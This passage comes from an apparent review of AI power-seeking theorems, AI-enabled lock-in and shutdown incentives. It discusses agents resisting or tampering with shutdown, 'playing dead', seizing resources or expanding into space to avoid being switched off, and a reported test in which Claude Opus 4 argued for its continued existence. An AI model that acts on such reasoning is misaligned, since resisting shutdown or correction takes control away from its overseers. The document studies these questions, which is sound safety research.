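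Gallow doesn't think these biases make Sia likely to disempower people. Other agents often force us to make decisions, so a future without people might offer her fewer choices. Getting rid of people might also leave more to chance, because she can't be sure how they would respond. And a bias towards an outcome can be too small to make it likely. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

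An option that leads to more choices can be less safe. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same offer again. With up to ten rounds, she has eleven plans, and all but one begin with playing. If each plan is equally likely, she plays the first round with probability 10/11. If she plays all ten rounds, her chance of surviving is 16%.

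A defender can object that this example, like Dreamland, depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It treats dying in round three and dying in round four as outcomes that Sia might value quite differently. If instead she doesn't care how many rounds she plays, and survivors can choose any of three prizes, she plays only if she prefers death to all three, which happens one time in four. In this version, the irreversibility of death counts against playing because death rules out several outcomes she might want.

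Another objection is that comparing plans in pairs is misleading. If nine of Sia's ten plans begin by buying tools, she will probably buy tools even if all ten are equally likely. Gallow's result about further choices already includes this effect. In a reply to comments on a draft, Gallow said that Sia is biased towards an early action that opens up many plans, but also against it if those plans leave more to chance, and that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. He thought critics could best challenge how he assigns probabilities to her desires. His assumption that her desires for different worlds are independent is an obvious one to question, because an agent that likes one world will probably like a nearly identical one.

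### Power without a complete ranking

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about goals than Gallow and reaches a conclusion more favourable to instrumental convergence. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in an outcome. Only the outcome matters to the agent. A plan gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

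A "random agent" maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about what it wants. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely assignment of utilities, no range of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The utilities don't have to be independent of each other. Tarsney proves results for four ways in which option A can give more power than option B. "Relabelled" means that some outcomes have changed places.

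| How A's lotteries compare with B's | What random agents do |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's and some others | More likely to choose A |
| A's extend beyond B's in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's and some others | At least as likely to choose A |
| A's extend beyond a relabelled copy of B's in every direction | More likely to choose A |

Turner and colleagues' theorems and the Dreamland problem both rely on relabelling, as in the third row. The first row does not, which makes it the best available answer to Thorstad. An agent that survives can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing as it would have got by being destroyed, and it can get others too. Extra options can't make it worse off, so the argument doesn't require counting states. But it does assume that the agent doesn't care whether it is idle or destroyed. Tarsney also acknowledges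 that real choices rarely fit the first two rows, because most actions rule something out.

When neither option contains all the other's lotteries, it may be impossible to say which gives more power. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any outcome to 25%, leaving the remaining nine at one in twelve each. An easily pleased agent, which gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and one a utility of 0, prefers to eliminate the bad outcome because its expected utility is then 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, prefers to raise the chance of its favourite, which gives it 0.25 instead of about 0.11. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose, because their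 choices depend on which kind of agent is more common.

This matters less if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no option is better, and almost absolute power is almost as attractive. In the example, the hard-to-please agent would accept up to a 75% risk of a worthless outcome for absolute power rather than settle for a 25% chance of its favourite outcome. The easily pleased agent that can already eliminate its one bad outcome would accept no risk. Tarsney expects convergence to tell us little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is usually risky. His exception for absolute or almost absolute power is worrying mainly for people who expect a single AI system to become far more powerful than everyone else.

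### If every door opened both ways

Letting the agent undo its choices shows which of these disputes concern irreversibility. Suppose the agent in Thorstad's version of the problem could return to the start after taking any exit, including the one to Dreamland. Patient agents would still tend to settle in Dreamland if it had the most states, but their first move would no longer commit them to anything. If Sia could exchange a prize she had taken without loss, she would have no reason to wait for a better one. In Tarsney's trees, an action that the agent can undo without loss leaves the same lotteries available as before, so the agent gives up no power by taking it.

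Reversible doors would not settle the disputes about goals, which concern whether an agent sees 100 sheep as 100 outcomes, whether training could easily have produced the permuted rewards, and whether Sia's desires for similar worlds are independent. Nor would they help rank Tarsney's two options for agents that are easy and hard to please.

Thorstad's first objection concerns both how far an agent would go to avoid shutdown and whether the harm to people would be permanent. How far it would go depends on what else it values. The harm would be permanent only if people had no way to regain the power they had lost. The theorems don't settle whether they could, because an agent may be unable to return from shutdown even in a world where people can recover from almost anything it does.

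## The view that advanced AI could make values or institutions permanent

Some researchers argue that advanced AI could allow an institution or a set of values to last for millions of years, which they call lock-in. Past empires and governments have all ended or changed greatly, usually within a few centuries, so people who lost their power to an AI system or a dictator might otherwise hope to outlast the new order. Lock-in is a trap only if people could have done better without it. Many would welcome, for example, a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation.

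### How long is permanent?

Unlike an absorbing state, a long-lasting state has some chance of ending, however small. If an order's chance of ending is the same every century, that chance must be about 0.007% for the order to have an even chance of lasting a million years (10,000 centuries). At 1% per century, it has an even chance of lasting only about 6,900 years.

The difference between an absorbing order and a very persistent one matters over very long periods. Suppose two possible orders, X and Y, each have a constant 0.007% chance per century of giving way to the other. If X comes first, the chance that it is in place a million years later is about 62%. After ten million years the chance is almost exactly 50%, so it no longer matters which came first. If both orders are absorbing, whichever comes first lasts forever.

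Path-dependence means that early events shape later ones, whether or not they fix them. The economist Brian Arthur modelled it with rival technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts this model to people who hand their work over to AI. The payoff from option A is

U = P/C + r × n,

where P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it takes, n is the number of users and r is what each user adds to everyone's payoff. Suppose P/C is 10 for A and 12 for B, and r is 1. If the first three users happen to choose A, the fourth gets 14 from A and only 13 from B, so she and everyone after her choose A. Once there are a hundred users, each gets 110. They could all get 112 by moving to B together, but anyone who moved alone would get 13.

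*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes lock-in as a stricter form of path-dependence, in which a past choice effectively puts the alternatives out of reach. The hundred users can count as locked in under this definition because, although they have a way back, none of them will take it alone.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have a real chance afterwards. They avoid the definition "almost impossible to change" because it depends on whose abilities count. For example, a dictator may be able to abolish his own regime but never want to. Modelled as an MDP, such a world can be communicating, so that some policy leads out of the dictatorship, but the dictator's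 policy never does. Lock-in in this sense therefore does not require an irreversible action.

### How regimes have ended

Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that lock-in would then be feasible, but say much less about how likely it is. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and let it defend itself, they argue, the institution could pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Their argument starts with the reasons past governments have fallen.

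| Cause of change | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government, or one power that dominates all others |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems that do not age and have stored copies |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | An end to major inventions, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
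| Rebellion | Soldiers stage a coup or let one happen | Loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and officials, and far more power than the population has |

Removing only one cause of change might do little to make institutions last. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age.

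### Keeping a goal unchanged

The institution needs an exact record of its goal. A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors would have thought about new problems, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, either AI systems or digital copies of human brains, for later officials to consult. Philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

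Digital error correction would keep the record intact. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check, independently of the others. The majority of three copies is then wrong about 0.03% of the time, the majority of five about 0.001%, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million checks. Better codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Errors are not independent if one event, such as a meteor strike, can destroy all the copies at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

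However, error correction doesn't stop an AI system from changing its goals as it learns. The institution can't freeze all its systems, because they need new facts to act competently. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution restart the original version for important decisions, give several copies the evidence in different orders, and compare their answers. It could also reset systems that do routine work, and have copies that have received less new information supervise those that have received more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a regime that keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model.

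If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could refuse to consider it. At the extreme, the institution could halt all philosophy and technology. This would protect the goals but might shorten the institution's life. A civilisation that stops inventing before it can leave Earth will end when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, in one or two billion years.

Using AI to lock in chosen values or institutions requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough, because the systems would need only human-level ability and roughly the right values, and a dominant institution with no competitors could use slow, expensive methods. If nobody solves even this version, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in control, rather than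 a return to ordinary politics.

### Disasters and rivals

Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ruining civilisation this century. If that risk stayed constant, an institution as vulnerable as humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so it would have to be hardier to be likely to last that long. They argue that it would be, because diseases don't infect machines, and nuclear power or stored fuel would keep it running through the years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.

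An institution could guard against rivals by assigning an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's income. According to figures that Finnveden and colleagues cite, computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. If that continued, the cost would fall to 1% of present world income in one to four decades, though they note that current hardware is approaching physical limits. They also doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space.

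They make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be stronger than the institution when the two first meet. Usable energy will also run out eventually, so even an institution that survives every other danger will end.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing information and resisting outsiders are solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

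### How much this century might settle

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". It covers effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. These effects can outlast any particular regime. For example, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world might matter forever, even if the government then changes many times in either case.

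Some of MacAskill's mechanisms give people more control over the future. Besides institutions run by AI, he describes immortal rulers and zealots who alter their own minds so that they can never doubt their religion. People may also be able to choose the values of the beings that come after them. For example, a dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need to watch them. Other mechanisms reduce disruption, such as an end to new inventions, a concentration of power in few hands, or weapons that favour defenders. Staying in power helps rulers whatever their values, much as POWER helps agents with many different goals, so he expects some rulers to use these methods.

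MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. He offers the figure as his own judgement and does not derive it. Suppose the future will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chance. His estimate could then mean that there is a one in three chance that this century settles which value it will have, or that the century is certain to move the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other.

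He also thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. In a model that records only whether Earth has a civilisation, human extinction would then not be an absorbing state.

### The first division of the stars

In MacAskill's account, a fixed supply of resources could produce lasting path-dependence without a world government. If star systems become much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds one can keep it, and others can get it only by trade or gift. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, the groups most powerful at that time may keep their advantage indefinitely. If a government auctions the systems, the richest bidders gain the advantage instead.

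This could happen early. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

The conclusion depends on the supply of systems being finite and on defenders having the advantage. If new systems kept coming within reach, a latecomer could catch up by settling them. If attackers could win, early holdings would matter less over time. Suppose group A starts with 60 of 100 systems and group B with 40, and each system has a 1% chance per century of passing to the other group. After 10,000 years, A would hold about 51 on average. If neither side can take a system by force, A still has 60 unless it trades or gives some away. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until armies found ways to overcome them, so the conclusion also requires that no later invention ends the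 defenders' advantage in space.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

Lock-in might also happen without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models how people and an AI system that learn from each other might entrench a false one.

In the model, N agents try to estimate an unknown number. One is an AI system, and the other N − 1 are people who exchange beliefs only with the AI. At each step, every agent takes its own noisy measurement and combines all its measurements so far with what it hears. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. All the agents mistakenly treat what they hear as independent evidence, so when a person's measurement comes back as part of the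 AI's belief, the person counts it again.

The AI passes its confidence to N − 1 people, who each weight it by λ₂ and pass it back to the AI, which weights it by λ₁. The confidence returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the threshold for lock-in is where this product equals 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so a measurement adds less each time it returns, and its total weight is about five times what it should be. Everyone becomes overconfident, but their beliefs still approach the truth because they overcount all their measurements in much the same way.

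With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. After 100 round trips, an early measurement counts about 190 million times, so new measurements hardly matter and the errors in the first few remain. Qiu and colleagues prove that the agents' beliefs then have zero probability of converging on the truth. If the product is exactly 1, the beliefs still converge on the truth.

Qiu and colleagues call the threshold "a relatively weak condition", because with 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But if the AI averages the people's beliefs, each person gets a weight of 1/100 and the product equals λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

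The entrenchment is also irreversible only while trust stays high. As with the dictator, it results from the policy the agents follow. Each person's own measurements still average out to the truth, and if everyone stopped listening to the AI, their beliefs would match those measurements at the next step. If both weights fell from 0.11 to 0.09 after 100 round trips, the extra weight on early measurements would disappear after about 90 more.

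Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that formed its views from theirs. A small language model played all the parts. On each of four topics from an online debating forum, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the prompts told the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which may have pushed them towards the extremes. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulations could not show whether evidence would have changed their minds.

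For real-world evidence, they studied a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. This variety fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a new version of a model, as they expected if models trained on newer human data narrow people's ideas. One of the three results did not hold up on some other measures. When they followed heavy users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. Even a real narrowing of topics over a year would fall far short of a false belief that evidence cannot change.

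*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers social networks in which a few people have very many connections. When values lock in among those few, the effect spreads disproportionately to everyone else. The paper also describes a loop in which institutions shape users, users shape AI systems and AI systems shape institutions. It suggests that this loop may be harder to escape than lock-in between one person and an AI.

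### Reasons to doubt permanence

No social order has come close to lasting a million years. If a typical one has an even chance of lasting 250 years, its yearly risk of ending would have to be 4,000 times lower for it to have an even chance of lasting a million. Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is weak evidence against such permanence, because AI could remove the causes of instability. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The comparison shows that turmoil can end, but a sceptic doubts that history has a stable state to settle into.

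AI would have to remove almost all the risk of the order ending. If the four causes in the table account for 99.9% of that risk and disappear completely, the order has an even chance of lasting 250,000 years, but only a one in 16 chance of lasting a million. Finnveden and colleagues say their list of causes is not exhaustive. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

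Goals might drift in all copies of an AI system at once. A majority vote corrects independent errors, but an argument that persuades one copy to abandon the goal will probably persuade similar copies. Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes only for correcting random drift, and rely on supervisors that have not heard the argument to correct systematic drift. An AI system might also pass every test and misbehave only in a situation the testers can't create, such as one where it sees the factors of an enormous number. Tools that read a system's internal computations might expose a plan to do this. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough for this.

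Control over outsiders might also fail. The main uncertainty Finnveden and colleagues mention here is cybersecurity, since a single hack could do worldwide damage if power is centralised.

Even if an order lasts for a very long time, its effects may "wash out". In the example of X and Y, an order with an even chance of lasting a million years made no difference after ten million. MacAskill replies that people who accept this objection have no reason to single out AI takeover as a long-term danger. AI systems that took over would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who thinks this would make the far future worse already believes that an event this century can predictably affect how good that future is. Sceptics who single out takeover are therefore inconsistent, but they can resolve the inconsistency by giving up their special concern about it.

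Finnveden and colleagues argue that if society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is 63%. But this supports a lasting effect only if the state is absorbing or nearly so. Suppose society has a 1% chance per century of entering some long-lasting order and a 0.007% chance per century of leaving it. In the long run, it spends over 99% of its time in such orders, but not always in the same one, and the first order has no lasting advantage over later ones.

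MacAskill's most direct answer is "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Doubling the period is not enough by itself to make the government permanent. If each stage has a 10% chance of failure, the government has about a 17% chance of surviving the 17 stages needed to pass a million years, and it is certain to fall eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling, even though it is never in an absorbing state. Whether it lasts forever therefore depends on how quickly it can reduce its own risk, and no past government offers evidence that any could keep doing so indefinitely.

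## Whether power-seeking persists when shutdown is temporary or resources are plentiful

The theorems about shutdown assume that it is permanent, but people switch most machines off only temporarily, for a night, a repair or an update. An agent that expects to be switched back on has less reason to resist shutdown. How much less depends mainly on how long it will be off compared with how far ahead it looks.

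### Two places that lead to each other

Turner and colleagues prove a result about states that the agent can move between freely. Suppose rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can get from s to s′, or from s′ to s, in one step with certainty. Their Proposition 5.5 then gives

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the POWER of s and s′ differs by at most 0.01, because an agent in s′ can move to s and then do whatever it would have done if it had started there. It loses one step, which hardly matters to a patient agent. In the workshop, the hall and room A are one such step apart. Rooms A and B are two steps apart, so their POWER differs by at most 0.02.

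"Off" and the hall meet the condition only if the operator always restarts the agent after one step. If the operator restarts it with probability p < 1, the proposition doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues give no figure for this case, but a short calculation gives one.

### What a restart saves

Take any reward function whose best policy from the hall never enters "off". Let V be the value of being in the hall and r the reward per step in "off". With restarts, the value W of being off satisfies W = r + γ[pV + (1 − p)W], so the loss from being off instead of in the hall is

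V − W = ((1 − γ)V − r) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Setting p to zero gives the loss from permanent shutdown, which has the same numerator but 1 − γ underneath. The chance of a restart therefore multiplies the loss by

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The table gives this factor as a percentage of the loss from permanent shutdown.

| Average wait for a restart | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
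| 10 steps (p = 0.1) | 53% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 steps (p = 0.01) | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 steps (p = 0.001) | 99% | 91% | 50% |

An agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. When the average wait is about that long, the loss is half that of a permanent shutdown. For an impatient agent, a long temporary shutdown is almost as bad as a permanent one. POWER behaves similarly. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the hall has 0.3 more POWER than a permanent "off", but only about 0.03 more than a temporary "off" when p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

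### A small loss can still decide

The agent still loses something by being off, and even a small loss is enough to decide its choice when nothing else is at stake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, somebody will press it with probability g, but the agent can try to raise or lower that probability. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that even slightly prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press.

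Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in room A and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.99, and can reduce the chance that the shutdown button is pressed from 50% to 40%. This reduction is worth 9.9 units of reward to the agent if shutdown is permanent, and about 0.9 if the agent restarts with probability p = 0.1 at each step. If interfering carries no penalty, the agent does it in both cases. If the penalty is 2 units, the agent interferes only when shutdown is permanent. The agent still prefers to stay on when restarts are possible, but a much smaller penalty is enough to stop it from interfering.

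A single temporary shutdown does not lower an agent's long-run average reward, but a patient agent may still prefer to settle in a particular state. With uniform rewards and p = 0.1, returning to "off" after every restart gives the best long-run average for about 23% of reward functions, compared with the 25% for which "off" is best when it is permanent. Most agents would therefore still settle somewhere else, even if they passed through "off" on the way.

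Repeated shutdowns, however, can lower an agent's average reward even if each one is short. If the operator switches a working agent off with probability 0.1 per step and back on with the same probability, the agent is off half the time, and its average reward is half what it could be.

### Coming back with a different goal

An agent may also expect its operators to change it before they restart it. If it judges the future by its present goal, its loss from shutdown depends on whether anything will pursue that goal afterwards. Suppose one restart in five produces an agent that never goes to room A. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss from being off rises from about 9 to about 27. If every restart produces such an agent, the loss is 99, the same as for permanent shutdown. A one in five chance of a changed goal also lowers the expected long-run average by a fifth, so using the average criterion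 no longer removes the loss.

Retiring an AI model raises this question in practice. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, partly to avoid irreversibly closing off options. Keeping the weights makes a restart possible, but a stored model that nobody ever runs again is as inactive as a deleted one.

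Anthropic also reports that in fictional test scenarios its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. This is only weak evidence that the model cared about what would happen to its goals after it was gone, since it might have responded the same way because its training data included many stories in which machines argue for their survival.

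It is unclear which shutdowns a language model would consider temporary. Its weights could survive while its memory of the conversation is lost, or the reverse. A restart that erases this memory could be a brief pause for a model that identifies with its objective but a permanent end for one that identifies with its memory. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) separates five things a model might try to preserve: its exact weights, its accumulated context, an archive of its earlier versions, its long-term objective and its stable preferences. In one kind of test, a maintainer proposes to end one of these permanently, and the experimenters record how often the model refuses.

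### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Temporary shutdowns can also distort what an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, somebody shuts the robot down and brings it inside, and it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is then at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

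Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its world. When somebody presses the interrupt button, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as standing still, with probability θ. Otherwise it follows its usual policy. They call the agent safely interruptible if, as θ rises to 1, its usual policy eventually becomes as good as it would be if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

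Whether an agent learns to avoid being interrupted depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning rates an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Sarsa instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even when an interruption forces that action, so it learns to rate places where people interrupt it as worse. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They fix Sarsa by having it update on an action drawn from its own policy when an interruption forces a different one.

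The proofs for these algorithms assume a finite communicating MDP in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so it can't obey the button every time. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the agent ignores the button with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, which is still 1% on the ten-thousandth visit. When it is free to act, it explores at random with the same probability, 1/√n.

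Suppose people press the button whenever the agent reaches the edge of a cliff, where one of its four possible actions is to step off. Over a million visits to the edge, this schedule makes the agent step off about 3.6 times on average. If the agent can climb back up, these falls are a small loss compared with what it learns, but if a fall is permanent, it has at least a 97% chance of falling before it completes the million visits. The assumption of recoverability therefore fails in just the cases where people would most want the button to work.

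Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, whether or not mistakes there are recoverable. But the result only concerns how well the agent acts from its current situation, so an agent that has already made an irrecoverable mistake can still satisfy it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the approach to several agents learning at once, and still requires them to explore forever. The rates at which the agents explore and obey interruptions change very slowly, to allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

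An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for an interruption. If its operators switch it off at two every morning, they would like it to put down what it is carrying at five to two, without trying to avoid the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem open and suspect that it needs a completely different solution.

### Shutting down somewhere new

An agent that shuts down in tests might not do so elsewhere. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study how well this behavior persists when the environment changes slightly. They call an MDP (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose value is within ε of the best reaches an absorbing "safe" state, such as being off, in at most N steps on average. Two MDPs are close if each state in one has a counterpart in the other where the same actions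 bring similar rewards and lead to similar states.

Their first theorem shows that if an MDP is (N, ε)-safe, any MDP close enough to it is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no other state in the new MDP is too similar to a safe one. This condition is needed to rule out what they call "playing dead". They replace the shutdown state with a near copy in which the agent gets almost no reward but has a tiny chance of leaving at each step if it tries. The new MDP can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet no near-optimal policy ever reaches the real shutdown state.

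Playing dead is much like the workshop with a very small p, except that the agent leaves by its own choice instead of waiting for the operator. With γ = 0.99 and p of one in a million, the loss from being off is 99.99% of the loss from permanent shutdown. The agent's incentives are therefore almost the same as under permanent shutdown, even though it is certain to come back eventually.

A second theorem by Gunter and colleagues covers agents with a fixed policy, including language models. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown, and let k = 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent takes to shut down. If there is one safe state and the environment changes by a sufficiently small amount x, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than k(k + 1)x. For x = 0.0001, this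 bound is about 1 percentage point when k is 10, but more than 100 points when k is 100, which provides no guarantee.

Both theorems concern only whether the agent ends up off. An agent that resists for 900 steps and shuts down at the thousandth counts as safe if N is 1,000. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that adding a small chance of shutdown at every step would make any MDP safe by their definition. They also expect their method to work less well for more capable models, because these can more easily tell a test from real use and so treat the two as less similar.

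Shutting down an agent may also fail to stop what it has already started. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt distinguish the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because an agent that created other agents earlier may be unable to shut everything down even if it later obeys. Gunter and colleagues can exclude such cases by counting a state as safe only if the agent has left no other agents running, though they admit this could be hard to measure.

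### Fuel that grows back

The argument about resources doesn't depend on shutdown. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent cuts down a wood it is indifferent to because the fuel lets its factory build 130 machines instead of 100. The example can also show how the agent's behaviour depends on the kind of resource.

Suppose the wood grows back. Felling all of it gives fuel for 30 machines once, while cutting a tenth of it every year gives fuel for three machines a year indefinitely. If the agent discounts machines by γ per year, the second plan is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is more than 30 when γ is above 0.9. Renewal therefore gives a patient agent a reason to keep the wood alive, but the agent still takes trees that somebody else may need.

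Plentiful resources remove an agent's reason to acquire more only if it already has enough and acquiring more has a downside. Suppose the agent needs just one working machine, and each machine works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The first three machines raise its chance of success to 90%, 99% and 99.9% in turn. A fourth would add 0.09 percentage points, so the agent builds it if gathering the materials has no downside, but stops at three if gathering them is as bad for it as losing 0.1 percentage points. Similarly, a small downside was enough to change the agent's choice about the shutdown button once the benefit was small.

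Some resources, such as maps, proofs and software, are non-rival, which means that one agent's use leaves just as much for everyone else. An agent has the same reason to copy a useful map as to cut down a useful tree, but the map's owner still has the map. Turner and colleagues' conjecture that patient agents gather resources to the detriment of others is therefore less plausible for non-rival resources. The agent would need a further reason to keep others from using the map, such as competing with them to reach a place marked on it.

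### Force, trade and the cost of failure

If the people in the wood defend it, the agent must weigh its chance of winning against what happens if it loses. They might also sell the agent the fuel. Suppose the price equals ten machines, so trade leaves the agent with 120 machines. The table gives the chance of success above which seizure beats the peaceful alternative.

| If seizure fails, the agent builds | Needed if it cannot trade (100 machines) | Needed if it can trade (120 machines) |
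|---|---|---|
| 0 machines, because people shut it down permanently | 77% | 92% |
| 50 machines, because people destroy half the factory | 63% | 88% |
| 90 machines, because people shut it down for a while | 25% | 75% |

Trade makes seizure less attractive in every row. In the last row, without trade, replacing a permanent shutdown with a short one lowers the chance of success at which seizure becomes worthwhile from 77% to 25%, because the agent loses less if it fails. Expecting a restart may therefore make an agent more willing to risk the behaviour that leads to shutdown, even though it also gives the agent less reason to resist shutdown. Operators could avoid this by promising an unmodified restart after routine shutdowns but not after an attempted seizure.

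The table assumes the agent must act now. An agent that expects to grow stronger could trade until its chance of winning passes the threshold, so trade gives lasting protection only if people can keep that chance low.

An agent might also find resources that nobody defends. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that an AI could reduce its exposure to human shutdown by gradually moving industry into space instead of dominating people. It would still have a reason to avoid shutdown, but it might prefer cooperation to conflict while it needed equipment that people control. The more the agent could gain from peaceful expansion, the higher its threshold for seizure would be. However, people would give up their ability to switch it off later.

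### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Calculations like these don't show whether real AI systems weigh their losses in this way. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a promising way to test this by adding shutdown requests at different points in ordinary tasks from existing benchmarks for software agents. This also avoids the risk that fixed shutdown scenarios can leak into the data developers use to train later models.

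Experimenters could keep the task the same and change only how long the agent expects to be off. If expected loss explains resistance, an agent that can resume in ten minutes should resist much less than one whose operators will delete it, unless its task is due before then. A small penalty for interfering should also make more difference when the pause is short. If the agent resists equally in every case, a trained habit of finishing tasks would be a better explanation. *ShutdownMod* cites work from 2026 in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, and either explanation could fit that behavior.

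A second comparison could keep the pause the same and vary whether the model returns with its memory, returns without it, or is replaced by a model with a different objective. If resistance rose only in the last case, that would suggest the agent is protecting its goal rather than its continued operation. The comparison would mean little unless the agent believed what the experimenters told it, so they would first need to restart it as promised several times.

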